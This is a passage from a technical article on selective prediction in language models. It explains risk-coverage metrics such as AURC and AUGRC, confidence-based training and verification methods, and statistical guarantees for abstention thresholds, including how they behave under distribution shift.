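- *Coverage at fixed error* is the largest coverage that keeps the risk at or below a target. For a target of 10% it is 40%, because the next setting has a risk of 10.8%.

The second figure shows a disadvantage of having few distinct scores. A threshold has to accept or reject all 25 answers at 0.80 together. If the software could show 20 of them, chosen at random, it would reach 60% coverage with an expected risk of exactly 10%.

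Researchers who compare methods without a particular use in mind usually report the AURC, the area under the whole curve. For N answers ranked from most to least confident,

AURC = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N,

where r_i is the error rate among the i most confident answers. If ties are in random order, the AURC of the running example is about 0.10, compared with 0.03 for a perfect ranking and 0.24 for a random one.

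One problem with the AURC is that it depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of its scores, so a more accurate model can have a better AURC with worse scores. A common remedy, the *excess AURC*, subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, which leaves 0.07 in the running example. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) points out that this doesn't completely remove the influence of accuracy.

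The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) also depends on how much of the curve the researcher includes. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a study that did not state the range it used. For a model with 63% accuracy, a perfect ranking of its answers has an AURC of about 0.01 when averaged up to 73.7% coverage, and about 0.08 over the whole curve.

The main criticism by Traub and colleagues concerns confident errors. An error on the most confident answer raises every r_i, and an error on the least confident one raises only the last. Among 100 answers, an error in first place adds 0.052 to the AURC, about seven times as much as an error in 50th place. Three invented rankings of ten answers show the effect:

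| Places of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 10th | 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| 5th and 6th | 80% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.100 |
| 4th, 5th and 6th | 70% | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.165 |

The ranking in the bottom row has more errors than the top one and separates them less well from right answers, yet its AURC is better. Traub and colleagues found the same pattern on a set of small photographs, where one method had better accuracy and AUROC than another but a worse AURC. The cause was a handful of confident errors out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

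Their alternative, in the last column, is the *AUGRC* (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve). It divides the number of wrong answers shown by the number of all questions instead of by the number of answers shown, and averages the result over all coverage levels. It can be calculated from two familiar figures:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

where a is the accuracy. It improves whenever either figure improves and the other stays the same. In the running example it is 0.067, compared with 0.029 for a perfect ranking and 0.120 for a random one. When Traub and colleagues used it to compare 13 ways of scoring confidence, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

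Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, consider the AURC's heavy weight on confident errors sensible, because users still see the most confident answers when the threshold is high. The AURC therefore suits systems with strict thresholds better than Traub and colleagues' criticism of this weighting suggests, as long as the marking is reliable. A few right answers marked wrong by mistake can distort the AURC badly.

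Both measures also treat all errors as equally harmful. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer. To set the penalties, language models compared four questions at a time and picked those where an error would matter most and least. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with one based on human judgments. *UtilityAUC* measures the average value of a model's responses as the software shows more of them, starting with the most confident. It ranges from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

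Half of the questions had no definite answer, and models should have declined those. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 61.7%, but Gemini had the higher UtilityAUC, 0.82 compared with 0.73. Gemini declined 91.9% of the unanswerable questions, and GPT declined 62.4%. We can learn little about confidence scores from this comparison, because it used only each model's choice to answer or decline. In a smaller test with five other models, using their stated confidence raised the UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07.

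### Asking a model to check its own answers

In May 2026, Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested how much a second look by the same model improves the curve. Five small open models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which requires scientific knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions. The study compared three scores:

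- *Average likelihood* divides the log-probability of each option by its length in tokens, and converts the results into probabilities for the options.
- *Total likelihood* does the same without dividing by length.
- *Self-verification* applies the P(True) method described earlier to the answer chosen by average likelihood.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model that gained most from self-verification:

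| Questions | Score | AURC | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average likelihood | 0.364 | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 0.143 | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | Total likelihood | 0.154 | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Average likelihood | 0.416 | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
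| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 0.371 | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Total likelihood | 0.266 | 37.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, withholding half of the answers based on average likelihood hardly reduced the error rate. With an error limit of 10%, the software could show 46.3% of the answers using self-verification, compared with 0.9% using average likelihood.

Total likelihood did nearly as well without a second query. It made fewer errors than self-verification at 80% coverage but more at 50%. A developer who wants the model to answer most questions would therefore choose total likelihood, and one who needs a low error rate would choose self-verification. Their AURCs are too close to show this difference.

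On TruthfulQA, self-verification did worse than total likelihood on every measure in the table, possibly because a model that has learned a myth will also mark it correct when checking. Some of total likelihood's advantage may come from choosing better answers rather than from measuring confidence better, since it can choose a different answer from the one that self-verification checks.

Self-verification could make the AURC worse for weaker models. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, was wrong on 73.5% of the TruthfulQA questions, and its AURC with self-verification was 0.807, worse than the score of about 0.735 expected from a random ranking. Size alone didn't explain the differences, since self-verification also made the AURC worse for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on both sets of questions.

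### Why calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient

The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score, as in the altered example earlier, ruins the calibration but leaves the curve unchanged, so scores can produce a good curve without being well calibrated.

Calibration isn't sufficient either, as the model that always gives 0.76 shows. For a less extreme case, suppose a developer merges the answers at 0.95 and 0.80 into one group with a score of 0.89. The scores are still calibrated, since 58 of the 65 answers are right, but the developer can no longer show only the 40 answers with 5% errors. For this reason, Rabanser and Papernot advise against calibration methods that sort scores into a few bins.

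With calibrated scores, a developer can work out the expected error rate at any threshold and use it to choose a point on the curve.

### Training a model on the AURC

If the order of the scores is what matters, training can reward a good order directly. Luo and colleagues do this with a method called RLSR (reinforcement learning for selection reward). As in RLCR, the calibration reward described earlier, the model gives an answer and states its confidence. The training program then ranks a pool of N responses by confidence. The response in place r, counting from the least confident, gets the weight

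α = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1),

and its reward is +α if it is right and −α if it is wrong. In a pool of five, the weights from least to most confident are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28. A confident error therefore costs about eleven times as much as the least confident one.

The weights come from the AURC, which equals the sum of the weights of the wrong answers divided by N. Using the AURC alone as a penalty would give every right answer a reward of zero, whatever its confidence. RLSR adds the positive rewards so that the model also learns to be confident when it is right. At each training step, the program ranks 1,536 responses, 32 to each of 48 questions, because ranking every possible response would be impractical.

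This reward doesn't encourage calibration. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is α(2p − 1), which rises with the weight α whenever p is above one half. In theory, then, an answer with a 60% chance of being right should get the highest possible confidence, just like one with a 90% chance. Under RLCR, the best confidence for the 60% answer would be 0.60.

The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B. "Standard" is the reward for correctness alone, and "Other datasets" is the average over types of questions not used in training.

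| Training data | Reward | AURC | Calibration error | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage | AURC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Standard | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.47 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.41 |
| Mathematics | Standard | 0.28 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 71.5% | 0.53 |
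| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.26 | 0.12 | 76.7% | 73.6% | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLSR | 0.24 | 0.18 | 78.8% | 76.4% | 0.45 |

RLCR had the best calibration and RLSR the best curve on both training sets. RLSR's advantage was large for HotpotQA and small for mathematics. It came from how RLSR ranked its answers, since RLSR was usually no more accurate than the other methods when every answer was shown. To check this, Luo and colleagues looked only at HotpotQA questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong. RLSR's average confidence was 0.89 for the right answers and 0.52 for the wrong ones, compared with 0.45 and 0.39 for RLCR.

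A test on medical exam questions was less conclusive. The models trained on HotpotQA got between 57% and 59% of these questions right, and the researchers looked for a threshold that would raise accuracy to 75%. No threshold did so with the standard reward. RLCR reached the target on the questions used to set the threshold but got only 72.2% on new ones, while RLSR reached 78.9% on both. The test mainly shows how few questions either model could answer at this error rate. Of the 1,273 new answers, RLSR showed only about 38 (3.0%), of which 30 were right, and RLCR about 18 (1.4%), of which 13 were right. One more right answer would have brought RLCR above the target.

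### Having a second model question the answer

Instead of changing the model, software can get a better ranking by having another model challenge its answers. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call their version *prover-verifier deliberation*. It works as follows:

1. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and lists three to five claims that support the answer.
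2. Another model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again.
4. The software shows the answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

The researchers tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. For comparison, they asked Sonnet each question eight times and counted Sonnet as confident if all eight answers agreed.

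| Method | Model calls per question | Coverage | Accuracy of answers shown | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | About 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Deliberation with at least one challenge | About 6 | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| Eight answers that all agree | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% |

Each method gives a single pair of coverage and accuracy values rather than a curve, which makes the methods harder to compare. Agreement had higher coverage and accuracy than the stricter form of deliberation, and it was probably better than the basic form too. If the software also accepted randomly chosen answers from those that agreement rejected, until coverage matched the basic form's 77%, accuracy would still be about 90%. Deliberation's advantage is that it needs fewer calls.

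The two methods also catch different errors. On 12 questions, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all eight times, and deliberation flagged eight of those 12 errors. Accuracy was 96.3% on the 54% of questions where both methods gave high confidence. Withholding the same number of unanimous answers at random would have left accuracy at about 91.5%, so deliberation added information to the ranking.

The method depends on a competent verifier. On the much harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the answers that passed Haiku's check were right 15.2% of the time, compared with about 22% for the rest. Showing only the approved answers would have raised the error rate, as in the example with popular myths, from about 80% to 85% here. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, the approved answers were right 59.0% of the time and the rest 31.0%.

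Sedoc and colleagues suggest that such a reversal can warn developers that the verifier can't judge the answers reliably, even when the correct answers aren't known. But the reversal is a difference in accuracy, so someone has to grade a sample of answers to detect it.

### Improving the curve instead of moving along it

Changing the threshold only trades coverage against errors. To get fewer errors at the same coverage, a developer needs a more accurate model or a better ranking of its answers.

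Suppose a second signal, without changing the model's answers, splits the 25 answers scored 0.80 in the running example into a group of 15 with 14 right and a group of ten with six right. The software can now show the 40 answers scored 0.95 and the better group of 15, for a total of 55 answers with three errors, a risk of 5.5%. With the original scores, showing 55 answers would mean picking 15 of the 25 at random, with five errors expected in total, a risk of 9.1%.

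Recalibration can't improve the trade-off between coverage and errors if it keeps the scores in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot compared several methods on image classifiers. *Temperature scaling*, a common form of recalibration, made the scores much better calibrated but left the trade-off almost unchanged. It can reorder answers slightly when there are more than two options, because it changes how the probability is spread among them. Combining five separately trained networks improved the trade-off most, since the networks' disagreements helped to identify errors.

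For language models, Phillips and colleagues improved most of the curves by adding a probe to entropy-based scores. *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* instead makes the choice of which questions to answer part of fine-tuning, and reports better abstention on trivia, common-sense and medical questions.

Rabanser and Papernot also divide the gap between a real curve and a perfect one into several parts, which helps a developer decide what to fix. Some questions are ambiguous, so even an ideal model would sometimes get them wrong. Other errors come from a model that is too weak, or from scores that rank the answers in the wrong order. A small test set adds random error to the measured curve. Finally, the questions in use may differ from those the model was trained on. In their experiments, mostly on images, the curve moved further from the perfect one as the new images became less like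 the training images. A threshold that gives a 5% error rate in testing may therefore give a higher rate in use.

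## Can a threshold guarantee an error rate?

A developer can set a threshold that guarantees an error rate, but only on average over many answers, not for any single answer. The guarantee has a small chance of failing, and it holds only while new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

The error rate seen in testing is not a guarantee, because it comes from a limited sample. In the running example, two of the 40 answers with a score of 0.95 (5%) are wrong. If the true error rate at this threshold were 10%, a developer would still see two or fewer errors among 40 answers about 22% of the time.

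Choosing the setting that did best in testing adds a downward bias to the estimated error rate. Suppose a developer tries ten scoring methods that all have a true error rate of 10%, and tests each on a separate set of 50 answers. Any one method has an 11% chance of making two or fewer errors, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 69%. The developer would probably pick that method and expect an error rate of 4% or less. The bias is smaller, but still present, when someone compares several thresholds on the same answers, because the results overlap.

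### The standard procedure

The usual solution is to compare the target with an *upper confidence bound*, a value that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a version for language models called CIC:

1. Choose a target error rate α, an acceptable chance of failure δ and a list of K candidate thresholds.
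2. Collect a calibration set, let the model answer the questions and mark the answers.
3. At each candidate threshold, count the accepted answers (n) and the errors among them (k).
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold, with a failure probability of δ/K.
5. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is at or below α. If there is none, show no answers.

Dividing δ by K corrects for testing several thresholds. Each bound has at most a δ/K chance of being too low, so the chance that any of them is too low is at most δ. The developer can then safely pick any threshold that passes.

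There are two common bounds. The *Clopper–Pearson bound* is the error rate U at which k or fewer errors among n answers would have a probability of exactly δ/K. The *Hoeffding bound* is simpler but usually higher:

U = k/n + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)).

The table applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the running example, with δ = 0.05:

| Lowest score shown | Errors among accepted answers | Observed error rate | Bound for one threshold | Bound corrected for four thresholds |
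|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 of 40 | 5.0% | 15% | 19% |
| 0.80 | 7 of 65 | 10.8% | 19% | 22% |
| 0.60 | 15 of 85 | 17.6% | 26% | 29% |
| 0.40 | 24 of 100 | 24.0% | 32% | 35% |

With a target of 20%, the procedure sets the threshold at 0.95 and shows 40 answers. Without the correction, it would set the threshold at 0.80 and show 65. A developer who trusted the observed error rates would choose 0.60 and show 85.

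Low error rates require many marked answers, even if the model makes no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors among n answers would be 0.99ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs this chance to be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

The smallest whole number is 299. Only accepted answers count, so if the threshold accepts 40% of questions, the developer has to mark about 750. A single error among the accepted answers raises the requirement from 299 to 473. Testing more thresholds raises it too:

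| Target error rate | Error-free answers needed, one threshold | Error-free answers needed, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 57 |
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |

The choice of bound matters a great deal. For 299 answers without an error, the Hoeffding bound on the error rate is still 7.1%, and lowering it to 1% would take 14,979 error-free answers.

### What the guarantee promises

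The procedure above gives a guarantee *with high probability*. If δ is 0.05, at least 95% of calibration sets produce either a threshold that meets the target or no threshold. In the remaining cases, the error rate can exceed the target by any amount.

Other methods guarantee the error rate only *on average* over calibration sets. Suppose nine out of ten calibration sets lead to thresholds with a 4% error rate and one leads to a threshold with a 14% error rate, all with the same coverage. The average is 5%, so a 5% guarantee holds. But a company has only one calibration set, and if that set is the unlucky one, its users will see a 14% error rate. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) makes the same point about its own average guarantee, and adds that the error rate in a test can exceed the target without contradicting the guarantee.

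*Conformal risk control* is a common way to get a guarantee on average. It works for quantities that can't rise when the threshold rises, such as the number of wrong answers shown divided by the number of all questions. With N calibration questions, of which k lead to a wrong answer being shown, it uses the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the new question as an error. The proof also needs the calibration questions and the new question to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. With a target of 10%, the method gives a threshold of 0.80 in the running example, since (7 + 1) / 101 is 7.9%. But 10.8% of the answers shown at that threshold are wrong. The method allows this because it limits errors per question asked, which is weaker than limiting errors per answer shown.

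*Conformal prediction* instead returns a set of answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one for, say, at least 90% of questions. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might return Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. This set counts as a success, although a user who picks from it at random will probably be wrong. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit the error rate of a single answer. Related methods remove uncertain claims from a long answer until the rest meets a target.

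### How recent methods compare

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies the high-probability approach to language models and to models that also handle images. It calculates a bound such as Clopper–Pearson from the calibration set and chooses the most permissive threshold that meets the target. CIC works the same way.

Dong and Shinnou tested CIC with seven open models on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and on trivia questions. They split the data at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. For Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA, with a target error rate of 10%, the Clopper–Pearson version showed 76.6% of answers, of which 9.2% were wrong. The Hoeffding version showed 72.0%, of which 7.9% were wrong. With a target of 5%, the Clopper–Pearson version found a threshold in every split, while the Hoeffding version found none in 89 of them.

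These experiments don't fully test the guarantee that Dong and Shinnou prove. Their proof uses δ/K, but their experiments use δ for every threshold. They justify this by citing fixed-sequence testing, which needs no correction because it tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, but the published algorithm doesn't stop there.

In one of their results, for Vicuna-13B with a target error rate of 5%, CIC found a threshold in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the error rate in those splits averaged 5.5%. A method that usually finds no threshold can satisfy the guarantee overall and still miss the target in many of the cases where it does find one, because the calibration set may have been misleadingly good in those cases.

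#### LEC and routing to a second model

Bounds that hold with high probability usually leave a gap between the target and the actual error rate. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, try to close it by aiming for a guarantee on average. Their rule adds up (error − α) over the accepted calibration answers, where error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and requires the total to be −1 or less. This is the same as

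(k + 1) / n ≤ α.

LEC uses the most permissive threshold that meets this condition. In the running example, with a target of 20%, it would choose 0.60, since 16/85 is 18.8%. It would then show 85 answers instead of the 40 that the corrected Clopper–Pearson bound allows.

The difference was smaller with real models and larger calibration sets. The table gives the share of a model's right answers that each method kept on CommonsenseQA, with a target of 10%:

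| Model | COIN, Hoeffding | COIN, Clopper–Pearson | LEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 60.4% | 63.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | No threshold | 13.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.5% | 86.8% | 88.3% |

LEC can also send a question to a second model when the first model's score is too low, and it withholds an answer only if the second model's score is also too low. It chooses both thresholds together and applies the condition above to the total number of answers and errors. With a target of 15%, an average of 3,080 correct answers passed with Llama 3.1 8B alone, 3,338 with Qwen2.5-3B alone, and 3,452 with the two together.

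With a target of 5%, Qwen2.5-3B had no valid threshold by itself but had one when paired with Llama. The pair gave 1,776 right answers, as many as Llama alone, so Qwen seems to have added nothing at that target.

#### The flaw in LEC and a proposed repair

LEC's guarantee doesn't hold in general. Wang, Ye and colleagues, who include LEC's first author, gave a counterexample in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (November 2026). In their example, when a model's answers are ranked from most to least confident, the first 10% are all right, the next 10% all wrong, the next 40% all right and the last 40% all wrong. With a calibration set of 25 answers and a target of 20%, LEC's error rate is 20.8%, averaged over all possible calibration sets.

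The proof of LEC's guarantee relies on an argument from conformal risk control that doesn't apply here, because the error rate among accepted answers can rise with the threshold. LEC picks the most permissive of all the thresholds that pass, so its choice tends to fit the calibration answers better than new ones. Adding a single error to the count doesn't always correct for this.

In practice, LEC's error rate was usually within its target or only slightly above it. Wang, Ye and colleagues tested LEC in 60 combinations of model, question set and target. The error rate exceeded the target in 21, but by less than 0.4 percentage points in 18 of those. The three larger misses all came from trivia questions with a target of 5%, where LEC accepted few answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, it accepted only 2.6% of the answers, and 7.3% of those were wrong.

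Their repair, SC-LEC, starts from a strict threshold that passes a test on separate data. It then lowers the threshold, but only as far as the safety margin at the starting point allows. The margin is

η = coverage × (target − error rate),

and the method uses a cautious estimate of it. Suppose the software then accepts up to h more of the calibration answers. In the worst case, every extra answer is wrong and uses up 1 − α of the margin. In the less cautious of two versions, the limit is approximately

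(1 − α) × h ≤ (N + 1) × η,

where N is the number of calibration questions. In one run with Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, η was 0.0806, N was 2,738 and the target was 20%, so the threshold could move past at most 275 further answers.

SC-LEC's guarantee combines the two kinds described above. With high probability over the data that certify the starting threshold, the error rate is at or below the target on average over the later calibration sets. *Learn then Test*, an older general method, can test each threshold with a Clopper–Pearson bound and a correction, as in the standard procedure. It promises that the threshold actually chosen meets the target with high probability, which is what a company using a single threshold needs. Wang, Ye and colleagues compared all three methods. The results below are for a target of 20%, and each cell gives coverage followed by the error rate among the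 answers shown:

| Questions and model | LEC | Learn then Test | SC-LEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0% / 16.0% | 99.9% / 16.0% | 77.5% / 7.8% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B | 94.7% / 20.0% | 88.2% / 17.7% | 60.7% / 8.8% |
| Trivia, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% / 20.2% | 57.7% / 16.9% | 39.0% / 10.4% |
| Trivia, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% / 19.9% | 27.9% / 15.6% | 0.4% / 12.2% |

Learn then Test is the better choice on this evidence. It showed more answers than SC-LEC in 51 of the 60 combinations, even when it used fewer than half as many marked answers. In the top row, the model's error rate was below the target with every answer shown, so SC-LEC withheld more than a fifth of the answers unnecessarily. Much of this withholding comes from starting at the threshold with the largest margin. Starting instead from the most permissive threshold that passed raised SC-LEC's coverage in that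 row to almost 100%.

#### The guarantee depends on the marking

In all of these methods, the person or program that marks the calibration answers determines what counts as an error. Dong and Shinnou marked a trivia answer correct if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, and found that Qwen2.5-7B was wrong 12.5% of the time. Wang, Ye and colleagues required an exact match with an accepted answer after standardising the text, and found that the same model was wrong about 55% of the time on questions from the same dataset. The prompts and the selection of questions may explain part of the difference, but the marking rule probably explains most of it. A guarantee of 10% errors therefore means little unless the reader knows which marking rule the developer used.

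### What an overall guarantee can hide

A guarantee for all the answers shown doesn't apply to each kind of question. Suppose nine tenths of the accepted answers have an error rate of 2% and the rest have one of 32%. The overall rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%.

A hospital might get this result if its system is reliable on common drugs but poor on rare ones. If the overall limit is α, a group that makes up a share p of the answers can have an error rate of up to α/p. With a limit of 5%, a group that makes up a tenth of the answers can have an error rate of up to 50%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies models that operate software tools, therefore proposes a separate limit for each role that a piece of information plays in a request to a tool.

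*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, July 2026) applies the same idea to groups of questions. The method sets thresholds for small groups, for the larger groups that contain them and for all questions together, and corrects for the number of thresholds. It checks each answer against the smallest group's threshold first. If the answer fails, or the group was too small to get a threshold, it moves to the next larger group. The method sets the larger groups' thresholds using only answers that the smaller groups' thresholds rejected, because these are harder than average.

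The researchers tested three small models on the ARC-Challenge science questions, with a target of 10%. They used the models' own confidence to sort the questions into easy, medium and hard.

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Error rate | Coverage, group thresholds | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

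With a single threshold, the error rate among the shown test answers exceeded 10% in 9–11% of 500 trials, although the allowed chance of this was 5%. The researchers attribute this to the small calibration set. Two other likely reasons are that they chose among 100 candidate thresholds without correcting for the number of candidates, and that the error rate in a test sample varies around the true rate. With group thresholds, the error rate exceeded 10% in 3% of trials for Gemma and in none for Qwen or Llama.

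Most of this improvement came from showing fewer answers. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to match the group method's coverage, it protected the worst-off group about as well. For Qwen, at least one difficulty group exceeded the limit in 1% of trials with either method. The group method's advantage is that it finds a safe level of coverage by itself, whereas they had to copy that level from it to set the single threshold.

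The tested version of the method also has a weaker guarantee than the theoretical version, because it uses the same calibration answers at several levels. Splitting the data avoids this problem but lowered coverage by up to 5.5 percentage points in the tests.

It is hard to guarantee an error rate for small groups because each group needs its own marked answers. With a target error rate of 10% and a correction for testing five thresholds, a group needs at least 44 accepted answers, even if all of them are correct. On a harder test with 57 subjects, splitting each subject into three difficulty levels would create 171 groups, most of them too small. Limiting the error rate in every group can also leave some groups with very few accepted answers, so a developer should check each group's coverage.

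### Why there is no guarantee for each answer

Could a developer keep making the groups smaller until each contains a single question? The calibration data can't support this. Suppose 5% of the answers with a score of 0.95 are wrong, and consider two possible explanations:

- Every such answer has a 5% chance of being wrong.
- The model always answers 95% of these questions correctly and always gets the other 5% wrong.

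If each question appears only once, both explanations produce the same calibration data. But under the second, some answers are certain to be wrong, and the score can't be used to identify them. A method that had to keep the chance of error below 10% for every answer under both explanations could not show any answers.

To do better, a developer has to assume something the data can't establish. The developer could assume that similar questions have similar error rates, which requires a reliable way to measure similarity, or that the score already reflects everything relevant to whether the answer is right. Thresholds for groups avoid such assumptions only because each group contains many questions.

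### When the questions, the model or the users change

Changes after calibration can break even an overall guarantee. In the example with error rates of 2% and 32%, if the harder group grows from 10% to 30% of the answers shown, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 11%, although the model is no worse at either kind of question.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* gives a limit on how bad this can get:

new error rate ≤ α + d,

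where d is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event. In the example, d is 0.2, because the share of the harder group changes by 20 percentage points. The limit is therefore 25%, far above the actual 11%. It covers any change of that size, but a developer can seldom calculate d without studying the new questions.

Salem and colleagues measured several changes on ARC-Challenge, again with a target of 10%:

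| Change | Model | With the old threshold | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions rise from a third to half | Qwen3-4B | Above 10% errors in 47% of trials | 0% of trials, with a threshold for each difficulty group |
| The prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning | Qwen3-4B | 20.3% errors, 67.4% coverage | 6.7% errors, 36.0% coverage, after recalibration |
| The threshold comes from a different test | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% coverage | 70.4% coverage, with 500 marked ARC questions |

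The first result is less serious than it sounds, because the error rate in those trials averaged 9.9%. Many of the failures must have been small, or offset by trials well below the limit. Defining hard questions by the same confidence scores that the threshold uses is also somewhat circular. But when the researchers used another model's scores to define difficulty, the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials.

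Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Asking Qwen3-4B to reason step by step raised its error rate to twice what the target allowed, while wording the prompt more formally left it at 7.8%. A developer can't tell in advance which changes are harmless, so the threshold needs to be tested again even if only the prompt changes.

A change of test can also make a system too cautious. With the threshold from a different test, the software withheld most of Llama's answers and all of the other two models' answers. Recalibration couldn't certify any threshold with 25 marked questions from the new test, but it reached 55.9% coverage with 100.

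The threshold also needs to be recalibrated when the model itself changes. Salem and colleagues compressed their models by storing the internal numbers at lower precision, and set a new threshold for each version. The average error rates stayed below 10%, but Gemma's coverage fell from 29.4% to 5.8% in the most compressed version. They didn't test the old thresholds on the compressed models, so their results don't show how risky it is to skip recalibration.

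Users can change their behaviour too, for example by asking more of the questions that the system seems willing to answer. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested an extreme version of this problem, with questions in an order designed to defeat the threshold. There were 16 such tests, based on medical exam questions and school arithmetic, with ten runs of each:

| Method | Tests in which the limit failed at least once | Tests in which every answer was withheld | Highest final error rate |
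|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 14 | 0 | 19.2% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9 | 14.6% |
| Learn then Test | 4 | 10 | 31.8% |
| The study's method | 0 | 9 | 11.4% |

The study's method runs a statistical test that stays valid at every point in the sequence, and it doesn't assume the questions are exchangeable. It stayed within its limit in every test, but in nine of them it did this by answering nothing. Conformal risk control also answered nothing in nine tests, so the extra protection didn't increase the number of complete refusals.

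The most widely applicable repair is to mark a fresh random sample of answers and repeat the calibration. This restores the guarantee for questions like those in the new sample, but not for the answers users saw between the change and the repair. The sample has to include answers the software withheld, because otherwise the developer can't tell whether a lower threshold has become safe.

### When the only safe threshold is to answer nothing

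Even with a perfect ranking of its answers, a model that makes many errors has to withhold some of them to meet a strict target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum. If a model has an overall error rate of μ and every error counts fully, the share it must withhold is at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

In the running example, with a target error rate of 5%, this is (0.24 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 20%. With the actual scores, the software has to withhold 60% of answers.

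If the risk floor described earlier is above the target, the software has to withhold everything. CIC found no threshold that met a 5% target for Vicuna-7B on CommonsenseQA in any of the 100 splits. The model was wrong on 41% of the questions, and even its most confident answers weren't accurate enough to meet the target. Marking more answers won't help in such a case. The developer needs a better model, a better score or a less strict target.

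In other cases the threshold may be safe, but the developer has too little data to show it. With a 10% target in the running example, the procedure rejects every threshold, including 0.95, because two errors in 40 answers give a corrected bound of 19%. With 500 marked questions instead of 100 and the same proportions, there would be ten errors among 200 answers at 0.95. The corrected bound would then be just below 10%, and the software could show those answers.

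More data wouldn't help with a target of exactly 5%, because the observed error rate is also 5% and the upper bound is always higher than the observed rate. A developer who wants to guarantee 5% therefore needs a threshold at which the model's error rate is below 5%.

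## What should be scored when the output is long or takes many steps?

So far, "one answer" has usually meant a few words, such as "Canberra". A biography, a mathematical solution or a repaired computer program has many parts that can be right or wrong separately, so the developer has to decide which unit to score:

| Unit | Example | What the software can do if the score is low |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One word, or part of one | Highlight it |
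| Reasoning step | One line of a calculation | Stop the reasoning and start again |
| Claim | "She was born in 1942" | Delete the claim |
| Whole response | A biography | Withhold it |
| Completed task | A repaired program | Reject the work and ask a person |

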